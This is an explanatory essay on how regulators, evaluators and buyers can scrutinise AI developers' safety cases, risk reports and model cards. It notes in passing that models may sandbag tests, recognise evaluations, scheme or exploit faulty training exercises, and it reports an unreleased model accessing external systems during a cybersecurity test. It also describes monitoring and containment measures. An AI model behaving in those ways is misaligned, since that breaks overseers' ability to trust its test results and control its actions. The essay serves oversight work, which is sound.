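# Judging an AI developer's own safety case

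## What a developer submits and who has to judge it

A safety case is a written argument that uses test results and other evidence to show why a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of oil platforms, nuclear plants and railways have written safety cases for decades, and AI companies have more recently begun to write similar documents about their own models. The developer, meaning the company that builds the system, usually writes the argument, runs most of the tests and chooses which results to include. A regulator, a public research institute, an outside evaluator, the company's own board or a business considering buying the product then has to decide how far to believe it. Here, "overseer" means anyone in that position.

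### The documents

Few of the documents an overseer receives are titled "safety case". The most common document is the model card, or system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe how it tested the model, what the model can do and where it falls short. Early model cards were a page or two long. Cards for the most capable current models can exceed two hundred pages, but much of that is test results, and readers have to work out what those results imply about safety.

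In a risk report, the developer does more of that work. It assesses the danger its own models pose, sometimes including models it has not released, and the report can come close to a safety case in form. A buyer is more likely to see a vendor audit report. An auditor examines one product, such as software that ranks job applicants, and the company that sells or uses the product pays for the audit.

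An overseer usually also needs the developer's safety framework to understand a risk report or a system card. The framework is a company policy that sets out which precautions each dangerous ability requires. A threshold is the level of ability or risk at which the policy requires more precautions. OpenAI's framework, for example, has thresholds named High and Critical. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares three such policies. All three set conditions for halting development or deployment if the developer's precautions prove too weak.

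A framework covers every advanced model a company builds, whereas a safety case covers one system. In a post for the UK government's AI Security Institute, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues suggest using the safety case to test a particular system against the framework. A developer that shows its model is below a threshold has shown that it followed its own policy. In an earlier paper, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue that the developer must also justify the policy by explaining why a model below that threshold is safe enough to release.

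### Claim, argument and evidence

The AI Security Institute's post breaks a safety case into a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. Suppose, for example, that a developer wants to add a chat assistant to a pharmacy chain's app, where adults can ask about over-the-counter medicines.

The claim is that, in this app, no more than one answer in a million will recommend a dangerous dose.

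The evidence comes from two tests. Pharmacists put 30,000 typical questions to the assistant and found no dangerous answer. Separately, the developer passed 10,000 deliberately dangerous answers through a filter that screens the assistant's replies, and the filter missed 50.

The argument connects those results to the claim. When a test produces no failures in *n* trials, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, or one in 10,000 here. The filter lets through 50 in 10,000, or one in 200. A customer sees a dangerous answer only when both the assistant and the filter fail, so the developer multiplies the two rates and gets one in two million, which is within the limit.

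The claim could be false even if every number in that case is accurate. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the two failures are unrelated. If a misspelt drug name confuses both the assistant and the filter, the filter may miss most of the assistant's wrong answers, and the combined rate could rise back towards one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit. A specific reason to doubt a step in a safety case, like this one, is called a defeater. Another defeater concerns the word "typical", since the pharmacists' questions may not resemble what customers will type.

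Buhl, Sett and colleagues divide the claim further, into an objective (the one-in-a-million limit) and a scope (adults, this app, non-prescription medicines). The case applies only within that scope, so if the chain opens the app to questions about children's prescriptions, the developer has to make a new case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues also insist that the objective concern an outcome. "We tested the assistant by the best available methods" describes a process, and a developer can follow a good process and still end up with a dangerous product. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, add the word "defensible" to the usual definition, which implies that the author should be able to answer objections of the kind just raised.

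The objective is much harder to test for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case in which the developer commits to keeping the yearly probability of an event that kills a thousand people or more below one in ten million. Nobody can run enough trials to observe a rate that low, so the developer argues instead that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried. Experts set a series of "red lines", abilities without which a catastrophe is implausible. The evidence consists of capability tests, outside experts' attempts to make the system fail, and forecasts of how much users might improve the model after release. The case includes a safety margin for a year of such improvements, after which the developer must write a new one. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness.

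Once a model has the dangerous abilities, the developer can no longer make that argument. It would then have to show that its safeguards work, or that the model will not use its abilities to do harm. In all of these versions, the conclusion depends much more on the argument than it does for the pharmacy.

### Where the practice came from

On July 6, 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990. He criticised the existing regime for prescribing solutions instead of setting objectives. Under the system he recommended, which became law in 1992, the operator of each platform writes a safety case that sets out the major hazards and how it controls them. The regulator, then the Health and Safety Executive, accepts or rejects the case, and a platform without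 an accepted case may not operate.

Piper Alpha made safety cases famous, but Buhl and colleagues trace their adoption to a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s in industries where assurance had meant following design rules. Critics objected that a company could follow every rule without examining the safety of its system as a whole. Regulators of nuclear plants, petrochemical sites and railways now also approve a safety case before they grant a licence.

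### Why the developer writes it

There is a serious case for having an AI company write the argument for releasing its own model, even though it has the most to gain from the release. The first reason is that most AI expertise sits inside the companies. They learn about a new model earlier than anyone else, and Buhl and colleagues point out that some of what company staff know is tacit, so they could not fully convey it even under a legal duty to share information.

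In August 2026, for example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that filters against bioweapons content had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a news story for The Next Web, that the gap lasted eleven months and that the company downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. An outsider testing the public product would have had little chance of finding the gap, because it was in a channel that only contractors used.

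A safety case regime puts the burden of proof on the developer. Everyone assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. If the overseer had to prove danger instead, it would have less information and usually less money than the developer, and its failure to find anything would count in the system's favour.

Third, technology changes faster than rules do. If a regulator writes a particular test into law, the test may mean little two model generations later, and in the meantime developers have no incentive to do better than the rule requires. A developer writing a safety case can choose whatever methods suit the system. Buhl and colleagues list the conditions that make this flexibility worthwhile: experts cannot say with confidence which precautions work, rules are slow to change, developers know far more than regulators, the risk is high,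 and the developers are few and rich enough to bear the cost. They judge most of these conditions likely to hold for frontier AI, but call high risk only "possible" because experts disagree about it.

They also acknowledge that safety cases can be long, technical and partly secret, which makes it hard for third parties to check whether the regulator is doing its job. Review depends on judgement, and a weak case may pass. A regulator that never has to specify good practice may also come to rely on industry for expertise. Critics have argued for years that safety cases in older industries give false assurance. Most practitioners consider them effective, but there is little empirical evidence either way.

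This argument supports the operator's half of Cullen's bargain. It gives a good reason for the developer to write the case, but no reason for anyone to take the developer's word. The company is the best author because it knows more than the reader, but for the same reason the reader depends on what the company chose to include. "How evidence prepared by the developer can mislead" covers how that dependence distorts the evidence.

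A more basic difficulty is that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system, according to Buhl, Hilton and colleagues. The open questions they list include how to word the top-level claim, how to quantify confidence in an argument, and whether future models might sandbag, that is, perform worse on a test than they could.

### Practice in late 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is probably the closest thing to a published safety case from a leading developer. One long section covers misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It presents a "core argument" supported by eight numbered claims, some with numbered sub-claims. Claim 1, for instance, is that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities. The section also lists limitations, such as the chance that models recognise tests more often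 than the company believes, and includes Claude's own review of the assessment.

Numbering the claims makes it easier to see which ones matter most. Claim 3 is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that runs through all its behaviour and that the company has failed to notice. Claim 6 is that if such misalignment did exist, catastrophic harm from it would be only "somewhat likely" to be prevented. The case for safety from that danger therefore depends almost entirely on Claim 3, and a reviewer with limited time would do well to begin there.

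METR has published reviews of two sections of this report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic also shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers AI that speeds up AI research. In that second review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reviewer can therefore accept a developer's conclusion about danger and still doubt that the developer has applied its own thresholds correctly.

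OpenAI has instead started with training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test. In guidelines published on September 28, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of this kind. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI ability.

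The guidelines are fairly specific about what the documentation should cover. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, sets out three technical parts:

- In training, staff and automated agents look for faulty exercises that a model could exploit to earn a high score without doing the task, and they track whether the model notices that it is in a test and adjusts its behaviour.
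- For containment, the company hardens the closed environments in which models run, keeps attacking them to find holes, and stores records of what its agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
- Monitoring has to catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and if staff do not acknowledge a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

The review procedure is more unusual than the document itself. A colleague writes a dissent report after looking for holes in the argument and separately estimating the risk, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies may read the documents, and auditors are to get enough access to verify them. The company is also to have a plan for immediately pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security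 flaw, might invalidate the case.

This design is better than having a single author and a single approver. But OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into effect when it published them, and the dissenter and everyone with a veto work for OpenAI.

### Who can stop a release

Inside OpenAI, senior reviewers can veto training. For releases, an internal advisory group makes recommendations under the company's safety framework, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Since 2024, a board committee above them has had the authority to delay a launch over safety concerns, as Peters reported for The Verge in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*.

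Outside evaluators cannot block a release. METR can publish a conclusion the developer dislikes, but it sometimes needs the developer's permission. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though it removed nothing. The UK's AI Security Institute can test models and advise, but it is not a regulator.

AI regulators are in a weaker position than their offshore counterparts. California and the European Union both place duties on frontier developers, but neither regime requires a regulator to accept a safety case before a release (see "What the law lets an overseer demand"). OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the California and EU duties. The United States has no equivalent national requirement. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked Congress for mandatory safety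 rules.

A buyer can sometimes obtain a safety case by refusing to pay for a product without one, even though it cannot keep the product off the market. Buhl and colleagues note that the UK Ministry of Defence requires a safety case for all the equipment it acquires.

Whatever their powers, overseers can check a developer's submission in three ways. They can look for flaws in the argument, which requires only the document. A careful reader of the pharmacy's safety case, for example, could spot that the assistant and the filter might fail together. They can also try to obtain evidence the developer did not show, such as an earlier round of testing in which the pharmacists did find dangerous answers. Finally, they can repeat the tests with new questions, including some with misspellings, and with pharmacists the developer did not choose.

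## How evidence prepared by the developer can mislead

The developer of the pharmacy assistant could mislead an overseer without writing a false sentence. Its staff might look only for reasons to think the assistant is safe. They might choose a test that the assistant was likely to pass, or run several tests and report only the best result. They might make a claim too narrow for the overseer's decision, or describe their results more firmly than the numbers support. People often do these things without meaning to deceive anyone, so an overseer who trusts the developer's honesty still has to check for them.

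### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes and overlooking evidence that does not. An engineer writing an argument that a system is safe can be prone to it, because the conclusion is set before the work starts. The best-known example of the possible consequences involves a British military aircraft.

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during the refuelling and reached a hot-air duct in the fuselage. The first of the design flaws behind the fire dated from about 1969. Haddon-Cave concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have exposed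 the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work on the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence finished it. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had been flying for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. The British military's manual on aircraft safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, lists some of the errors in it. The safety case relied on a fire detection and suppression system in the part of the aircraft where the fire later started, but that part had none. It stated that the hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started, but crews used it throughout the flight. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, although the fleet had about 30 such leaks in 1988 and was still having one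 a fortnight in 2006.

Anyone who flew or serviced the aircraft could have corrected these statements. But in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the people who wrote the safety case had not involved the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base, very few of whom knew it existed.

The ministry also had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, whose staff signed off BAE's work without having read any of BAE's reports. BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the one that destroyed the aircraft, and it deliberately did not tell its customer how many. The Nimrod case therefore involved deception as well as honest error. But nobody at the ministry read the reports carefully either, and its project team later rated the fatal fire hazard "tolerable".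 BAE's concealment does not explain that rating, which probably came from the belief that the aircraft was safe anyway.

To detect confirmation bias, an overseer can ask what the developer did to prove its safety case wrong. People who have searched seriously for danger have usually found something, such as an unexpected hazard, a failed test or a reason to change the design. If the safety case reports nothing like this, the developer may not have looked. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, described a related warning sign, the "apologetic safety case", in which engineers write the argument after the design is final and explain away each problem: "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because..." An overseer can also compare the safety case with records that other people wrote. For the Nimrod, the leak figures alone would have discredited the estimate.

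Feakins and colleagues see a similar weakness in much of the work on AI safety cases, where the argument for releasing a model is that its developer found nothing wrong with it. They point out that aircraft engineers judge a plane safe because of decisions made throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm, not because it didn't crash in testing. A developer that relies on having found nothing needs to show that it searched well, which it is poorly placed to judge.

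### Leveson's criticism of safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the safety case method is itself a problem. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe, and people writing such an argument are inclined to collect evidence that supports it. According to Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Leveson also complains that engineers tend to write the case after the design is finished, when it can no longer improve the system, and that they come to see the document as the goal. In a 2014 thread on the System Safety Mailing List, a forum for safety engineers, Andrew Rae described Leveson's worry that regulators slip into the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when they should be acting as adversaries.

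Her most disputed claim, quoted in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, is that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". But John Rushby (2015), in a report for the research institute SRI, writes that reportable accidents in Britain's offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade of the reforms that followed Piper Alpha. Neither is much evidence for or against safety cases, because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any regime and the disaster led to other changes besides safety cases.

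Defenders of safety cases accept part of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, reject the premise that engineers only ever write the case at the end of development, but they call the risk of confirmation bias credible. Because it is so hard to measure whether any safety method is worth its cost, they say it is more useful to ask whether the alternatives do better. A rail engineer quoted on the System Safety Mailing List agreed with Leveson about the bias but thought it was common in every kind of regulation. That seems right, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Under a rulebook, the regulator specifies which evidence the developer must produce. Rushby notes that a safety case regime leaves that choice to the developer as well, so a biased author has more room to select favorable evidence.

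Hawkins proposes that the people writing a safety case look for challenges to each step in the argument before they take the next one. They look for evidence that the claim is false, and for reasons to doubt that their support, even if true, establishes it. In his example, an insulin pump, the writers treat the claim that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use" as a proposal to investigate, and they may end up rejecting it. Independent reviewers then examine the result. This is sensible, but Hawkins only illustrates the method and does not test whether it reduces confirmation bias. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is pessimistic, citing research which found that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of the bias.

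Haddon-Cave had good reason to give up on safety cases, but he calls them "invaluable" when people use them properly. He wanted the military to write its own, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and to rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. The ministry rejected risk cases, according to Feakins and colleagues. A new name would probably have achieved little anyway. If Hobbs is right, someone other than the safety case's author has to look for contrary evidence, and QinetiQ's performance shows that appointing an independent adviser does not ensure this.

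### Choosing which test to run

A developer can report every result in full and still skew the outcome by choosing beforehand what to test. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how far this can go when the reader reasons correctly from the evidence. In their example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants every defendant convicted. He must by law report everything his investigation finds, but he chooses what to investigate. By choosing well, he can get 60% of defendants convicted, even though the judge knows how he chose.

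The same arithmetic works for a safety test. Suppose that 60 systems in every 100 are safe, and that the overseer approves a system only if the chance that it is safe is at least 75%. With no test, the overseer approves nothing. With a perfect test, it would approve the 60 safe systems. The developer instead chooses a test that every safe system passes and that half of the unsafe ones pass too. Out of 100 systems, 60 safe ones and 20 unsafe ones pass, so the chance that a passing system is safe is

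0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.75.

That just meets the overseer's standard. The developer wins approval 80% of the time, even though only 60% of systems are safe and the overseer reasons correctly.

The overseer is also no better off than if it had rejected every system. A 75% standard makes sense for an overseer that thinks approving an unsafe system does three times as much harm as approving a safe one does good, so the 20 bad approvals cancel out the 60 good ones. The overseer would do better if it could commit to approving nothing below 90%, because the developer would then have to choose a test that at most one in six unsafe systems could pass. The commitment has to be believable, though, because an overseer whose real standard is 75% will want to approve a system once it is shown to have an 80% chance of being safe.

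Real overseers usually know less about the test than the judge does. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume the judge knows how the test works, including how often it would clear a guilty defendant. An overseer reading about an AI company's test may not know what share of dangerous models would pass it, and may mistake a lenient test for a strict one.

A pass means little unless the developer also reports how often the test catches a system known to be dangerous. In the pharmacy case, the overseer could ask the pharmacists to put their 30,000 questions to an assistant that the developer has deliberately made faulty. If that assistant also gives no dangerous answers, the questions were too easy.

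### Reporting only some results

Suppose the test is reasonable, but the developer runs several like it and reports only one that the model passed. Say that 20% of models are dangerous, that safe models always pass, and that each test independently catches a dangerous model 70% of the time. A dangerous model then has a 30% chance of passing any one test, but its chance of passing at least one of four is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

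Before any test, the chance that the model is dangerous is 20%. If a safe model always produces the result the overseer sees, and a dangerous model produces it with probability *q*, the chance that the model is dangerous given that result is 0.2*q* / (0.8 + 0.2*q*).

| What the developer did | How often a dangerous model yields this result | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Ran one test and reported the pass | 30% | 7% |
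| Ran four tests and reported one pass | 76% | 16% |
| Ran ten tests and reported one pass | 97% | 19.5% |
| Ran four tests and reported four passes | 0.8% | 0.2% |

A passed test looks the same in a report whether the developer ran only that test or ran ten and reported the best result. An overseer who assumes there was only one test will think the danger has fallen to 7%, but if the developer picked the result from ten, the overseer has learned almost nothing. The same ten tests could have been very reassuring if the developer had reported all the results.

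The 0.2% figure holds only if the tests are independent. Four versions of the same test tend to miss the same models, and if they all share one blind spot, passing all four is no stronger evidence than passing one. So the number of tests a developer reports can also mislead an overseer who doesn't know how much the tests differ.

Selective reporting shows up as gaps in the safety case. The developer may not say how many tests it ran, or may report a result for one version of the model but not for the version it released. It may also leave out, without explanation, a test that it included in its report on the previous model. The overseer can ask for the specific information that is missing, though a gap doesn't prove that the missing results were bad.

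### Why silence does not always give the developer away

A well-known counterargument from economics is that sellers will disclose what they know, because a sensible buyer treats a seller's silence as bad news. Sanford Grossman made this argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), as did Paul Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

Suppose ten developers each have a safety score for their model, from 1 (worst) to 10 (best). They can withhold the score but cannot lie about it. Overseers assume that any developer who says nothing has the average score of the silent group. While all ten are silent, that average is 5.5, so the developers with scores of 6 or more gain by publishing. The average among the rest is now 3, so the developers with 4 and 5 publish. The average drops to 2 and the developer with a 3 publishes, then it drops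 to 1.5 and the developer with a 2 publishes. Only the developer with a 1 has no reason to publish, and by then everyone can work out its score.

If the overseer knows that the developer ran four tests but sees only one pass, it should ask why a company with four passes would hide three of them. Safe models always pass in this example, so a single hidden failure would prove that the model was dangerous.

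The overseer can only reason this way if it knows that the other tests exist. Suppose half of all developers run one test and half run four, and the overseer can't tell which is which. If it sees a single pass, it should estimate the risk at about 12%. That is too high for the honest developer who ran one test, whose model carries a 7% risk, and too low for the one who picked its result from four, who benefits from being grouped with honest developers. Drug regulators can deal with this by obtaining every trial (see "What the law lets an overseer demand").

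For silence to suggest that a developer is hiding something, disclosure must also have few drawbacks. A company may withhold a test of its model's knowledge of bioweapons because the details would help an attacker, or withhold a training method because a rival would copy it. A developer with something to hide can give the same reasons.

The reader of a safety case also has to notice what is missing and be able to act on it. The Nimrod project team had BAE's reports but did not read them carefully. If an overseer has no power to refuse a release, the developer loses little by staying silent, however suspicious the overseer is.

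Even if all these conditions hold, disclosure only stops developers from hiding results. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example hides nothing. A rule requiring developers to publish every test they run would still let them choose lenient tests, and might encourage them to skip tests they expected to fail.

### Narrowing the claim

Every safety case has to limit its claim, and the military manual calls it unconvincing to claim that an aircraft is safe for all operations in all environments. The limits become a problem when the claim covers less than the decision it is supposed to support.

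Suppose the pharmacy's developer tests its assistant in English, Spanish and Polish and gets several dangerous answers in Polish. It could rewrite the claim to cover English and Spanish only. That is proper if the app then refuses questions in Polish. If the app still answers them, every statement in the safety case is still true, but the case no longer covers Polish-speaking customers.

Evidence can also become misleading as a system ages. Haddon-Cave complained that people writing safety cases assessed old military aircraft "as designed", ignoring decades of wear and repair. The insulation meant to keep the Nimrod's hot-air duct from igniting fuel had gaps and was in poor condition in places.

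It can be hard to tell what an AI safety case covers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) examined an argument by Google DeepMind, Google's AI company, that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. The top-level claim was very broad, but the case appeared to cover only harm from misalignment. The reviewers could not tell whether it also covered a person misusing a model that was itself scheming. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by DeepMind's staff or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees, or whether "the model" included the tools and long-term memory it might have when people used it.

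An overseer can guard against this by writing down what the decision covers before reading the claim: which version of the system, with which tools, for which users, and until when. The developer has offered no evidence for anything on that list that the claim does not cover.

### A summary stronger than the data

Many overseers and most board members and journalists read only the summary. The pharmacists found no dangerous answer in 30,000 questions, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in 10,000, but a developer might summarise this as "the assistant does not give dangerous advice". If customers ask a million questions a month and the filter misses the same errors, the assistant could give a hundred dangerous answers a month.

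Developers can also exaggerate their evidence by how they label it. DeepMind's safety case argued that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and labelled the support for this claim "threat modelling and examples". Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph that amounted to an intuitive analogy. Elsewhere in the case, "expert consensus" referred to two sources, which the reviewers thought supported only a weaker claim. The reviewers praised the case for being unusually explicit about its own structure, which allowed them to check the labels.

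Diagrams can also hide problems. Safety engineers often draw their arguments as charts, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Kelly warned that a box reading "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" may point to a log in which the status of those hazards is much less clear-cut. Haddon-Cave has seen charts several yards long and thinks their complexity falsely reassures readers.

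An overseer can check whether a summary overstates its evidence by taking the most reassuring sentence, finding the test or document behind it, and writing a new sentence from that evidence alone. If the new sentence needs a qualifier that the original lacked, such as "probably" or "in the cases we tried", the summary has overstated the result.

### How large the bias is in drug trials

Medicine has the best measurements of how results differ when the seller produces the evidence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, examined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the treatment worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 in every 100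 studies with other funding found that a treatment worked, about 64 in every 100 sponsored studies would. The review had too little data on side effects to tell whether the two groups differed.

The summaries leaned as well. In sponsored studies, the conclusions agreed with the results less often than they did in independent ones.

Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation, since companies have good reason to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work, while an independent team may test more doubtful ones. Lundh and colleagues also compared the studies on standard measures of quality, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments and whether they kept track of them. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment, so sloppy work does not explain the difference. More plausible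 explanations are that sponsors compared their drug with a weak rival or an unsuitable dose, or left whole trials unpublished.

The 27% can't be reliably converted into a figure for AI. AI developers sometimes publish bad news about themselves, as Anthropic did about its missing filters. But drug companies generally have to register a trial and name its main outcome before they see the results, while an AI developer can often choose what to report after seeing how its model performed. The bias could well be larger in AI, and the drug trials suggest that an overseer would not find it by checking only whether the developer ran its tests competently.

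## Reading a model card for what it leaves out

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card as a standard form for comparing models before choosing one. It had nine headings, including intended use, evaluation data and caveats. They wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide poor results for one group. According to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021), they also acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it.

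Model cards soon became routine. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 of them and found that they had a moderate effect on model downloads. This effect gives developers a commercial reason to write attractive cards.

A model card for a smile detector may need only two pages, because the detector does one thing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has about 210. About 16 of those pages concern whether the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, while 27 cover the company's assessment of the model's own welfare and 40 cover its general abilities. A reader with limited time should pick out the few claims that bear on the decision and look for the tests behind each one.

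### Six questions for each claim

- Which version of the model did the developer test?
- What tools did the model have, and how hard did the developer try to draw out its abilities?
- How well do people do on the same test?
- What result would have counted as dangerous?
- Who ran the test?
- Which tests are missing?

The version matters because one name can cover several models that behave very differently. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. In one test, it asked the model for help evading the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model refused every request when all its normal safeguards were on, while a version with no biological safeguards refused none. With the separate biology filters off, an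 early version refused 2.1% of requests. After SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, the company supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters.

A developer should test a model without safeguards to support a claim about what the model can do, because safeguards can hide an ability. To support a claim about what customers will encounter, it should test the version they will get. Anthropic states which version it used for each test of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. But its summary describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards", while its account of the tests describes Mythos 5.1 as having none. Some versions have no card at all, such as GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover.

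Many models can reason for a short or a long time before they answer, and this setting can change a score as much as the model version does. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, because most people use those, and its ability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit of the model's ability. Both choices are reasonable, but a reader can't infer from those safety scores how the model handles a harmful request when it reasons at length.

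A score also means little without a human comparison. GPT-6.2 Astra got about 61% on a virology test on which experts average about 22%. Without the expert average, 61% might sound mediocre. SecureBio left out the questions the model refused, so the 61% measures what the model knows and not how much help an ordinary user would get.

Developers are often vague about what result would have worried them. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards could run a covert influence campaign, and the score fell within the range the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test had apparently become so easy that it could not measure differences between strong models, and because the targets were simulated people. Both are real faults, but the second would have been a fault at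 any score, so an overseer should ask whether Anthropic would also have called a low score inconclusive. Only a rule written down before the test could answer that convincingly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) partly provides such a rule by grouping its biology tests by the threshold they inform and putting exploratory ones under a separate heading, which at least shows which results were supposed to matter.

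Anthropic ran most of the tests in its model card itself. When a developer cites an outside test, the dates and the choice of methods are worth checking. SecureBio chose its own methods, and OpenAI suggested ways to get the model to perform at its best. SecureBio delivered its first findings four days after receiving access and its final report four days before the public release.

Missing tests are the hardest omissions to spot because nothing on the page marks them. The easiest way to find them is to compare the new card with the developer's previous one and list what is gone. Comparing it with a rival's card also helps. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews each major card, remarks in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's cards lack a lot of what Anthropic's include.

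### How complete the cards are

For specialists, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) provides a more detailed checklist of 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, with examples of reporting that McCaslin and colleagues consider exemplary. They wrote it because developers' reports often gave outsiders too little information to judge whether a test was any good.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each included useful details that the other two lacked. All three were weak on sample questions and exact test conditions, so even a careful reader could not have fully answered the question about tools and effort. The reports came out before the checklist, so they show what developers disclosed without being prompted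 by it.

Google's delay in publishing the Gemini card had already caused a dispute. The company opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 as an "experimental" model but didn't publish a card until April, and the card gave few details about tests for dangerous abilities. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a promise it had made at an international summit in Seoul the year before. Google replied that it had tested the model and was keeping its commitments. The two sides could both be right about the facts, since a company can test a model thoroughly and publish nothing. But outsiders had no way to tell whether Google had tested this one thoroughly while people were already using it.

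A broader measure of openness fell in 2025. In the yearly Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers score AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models and practices. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. Some of that fall may be due to the new questions and companies added to the index in 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all landed in the middle of the ranking. The researchers suspect that these companies want to avoid a bad score but see little to gain from a very good one. Companies that wrote their own transparency reports for the index scored considerably higher, so a score partly reflects how much effort a company put into reporting.

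None of these scores measures whether the tests were good. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which describes a system for rating how fully developers report their tests, states that a high rating reflects the reporting and not the thoroughness of the test. A developer could therefore get full marks for completely describing a weak test. The system also gives no credit for discussing contamination, which happens when a model has seen the test's answers during training.

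### When the results don't support the conclusion

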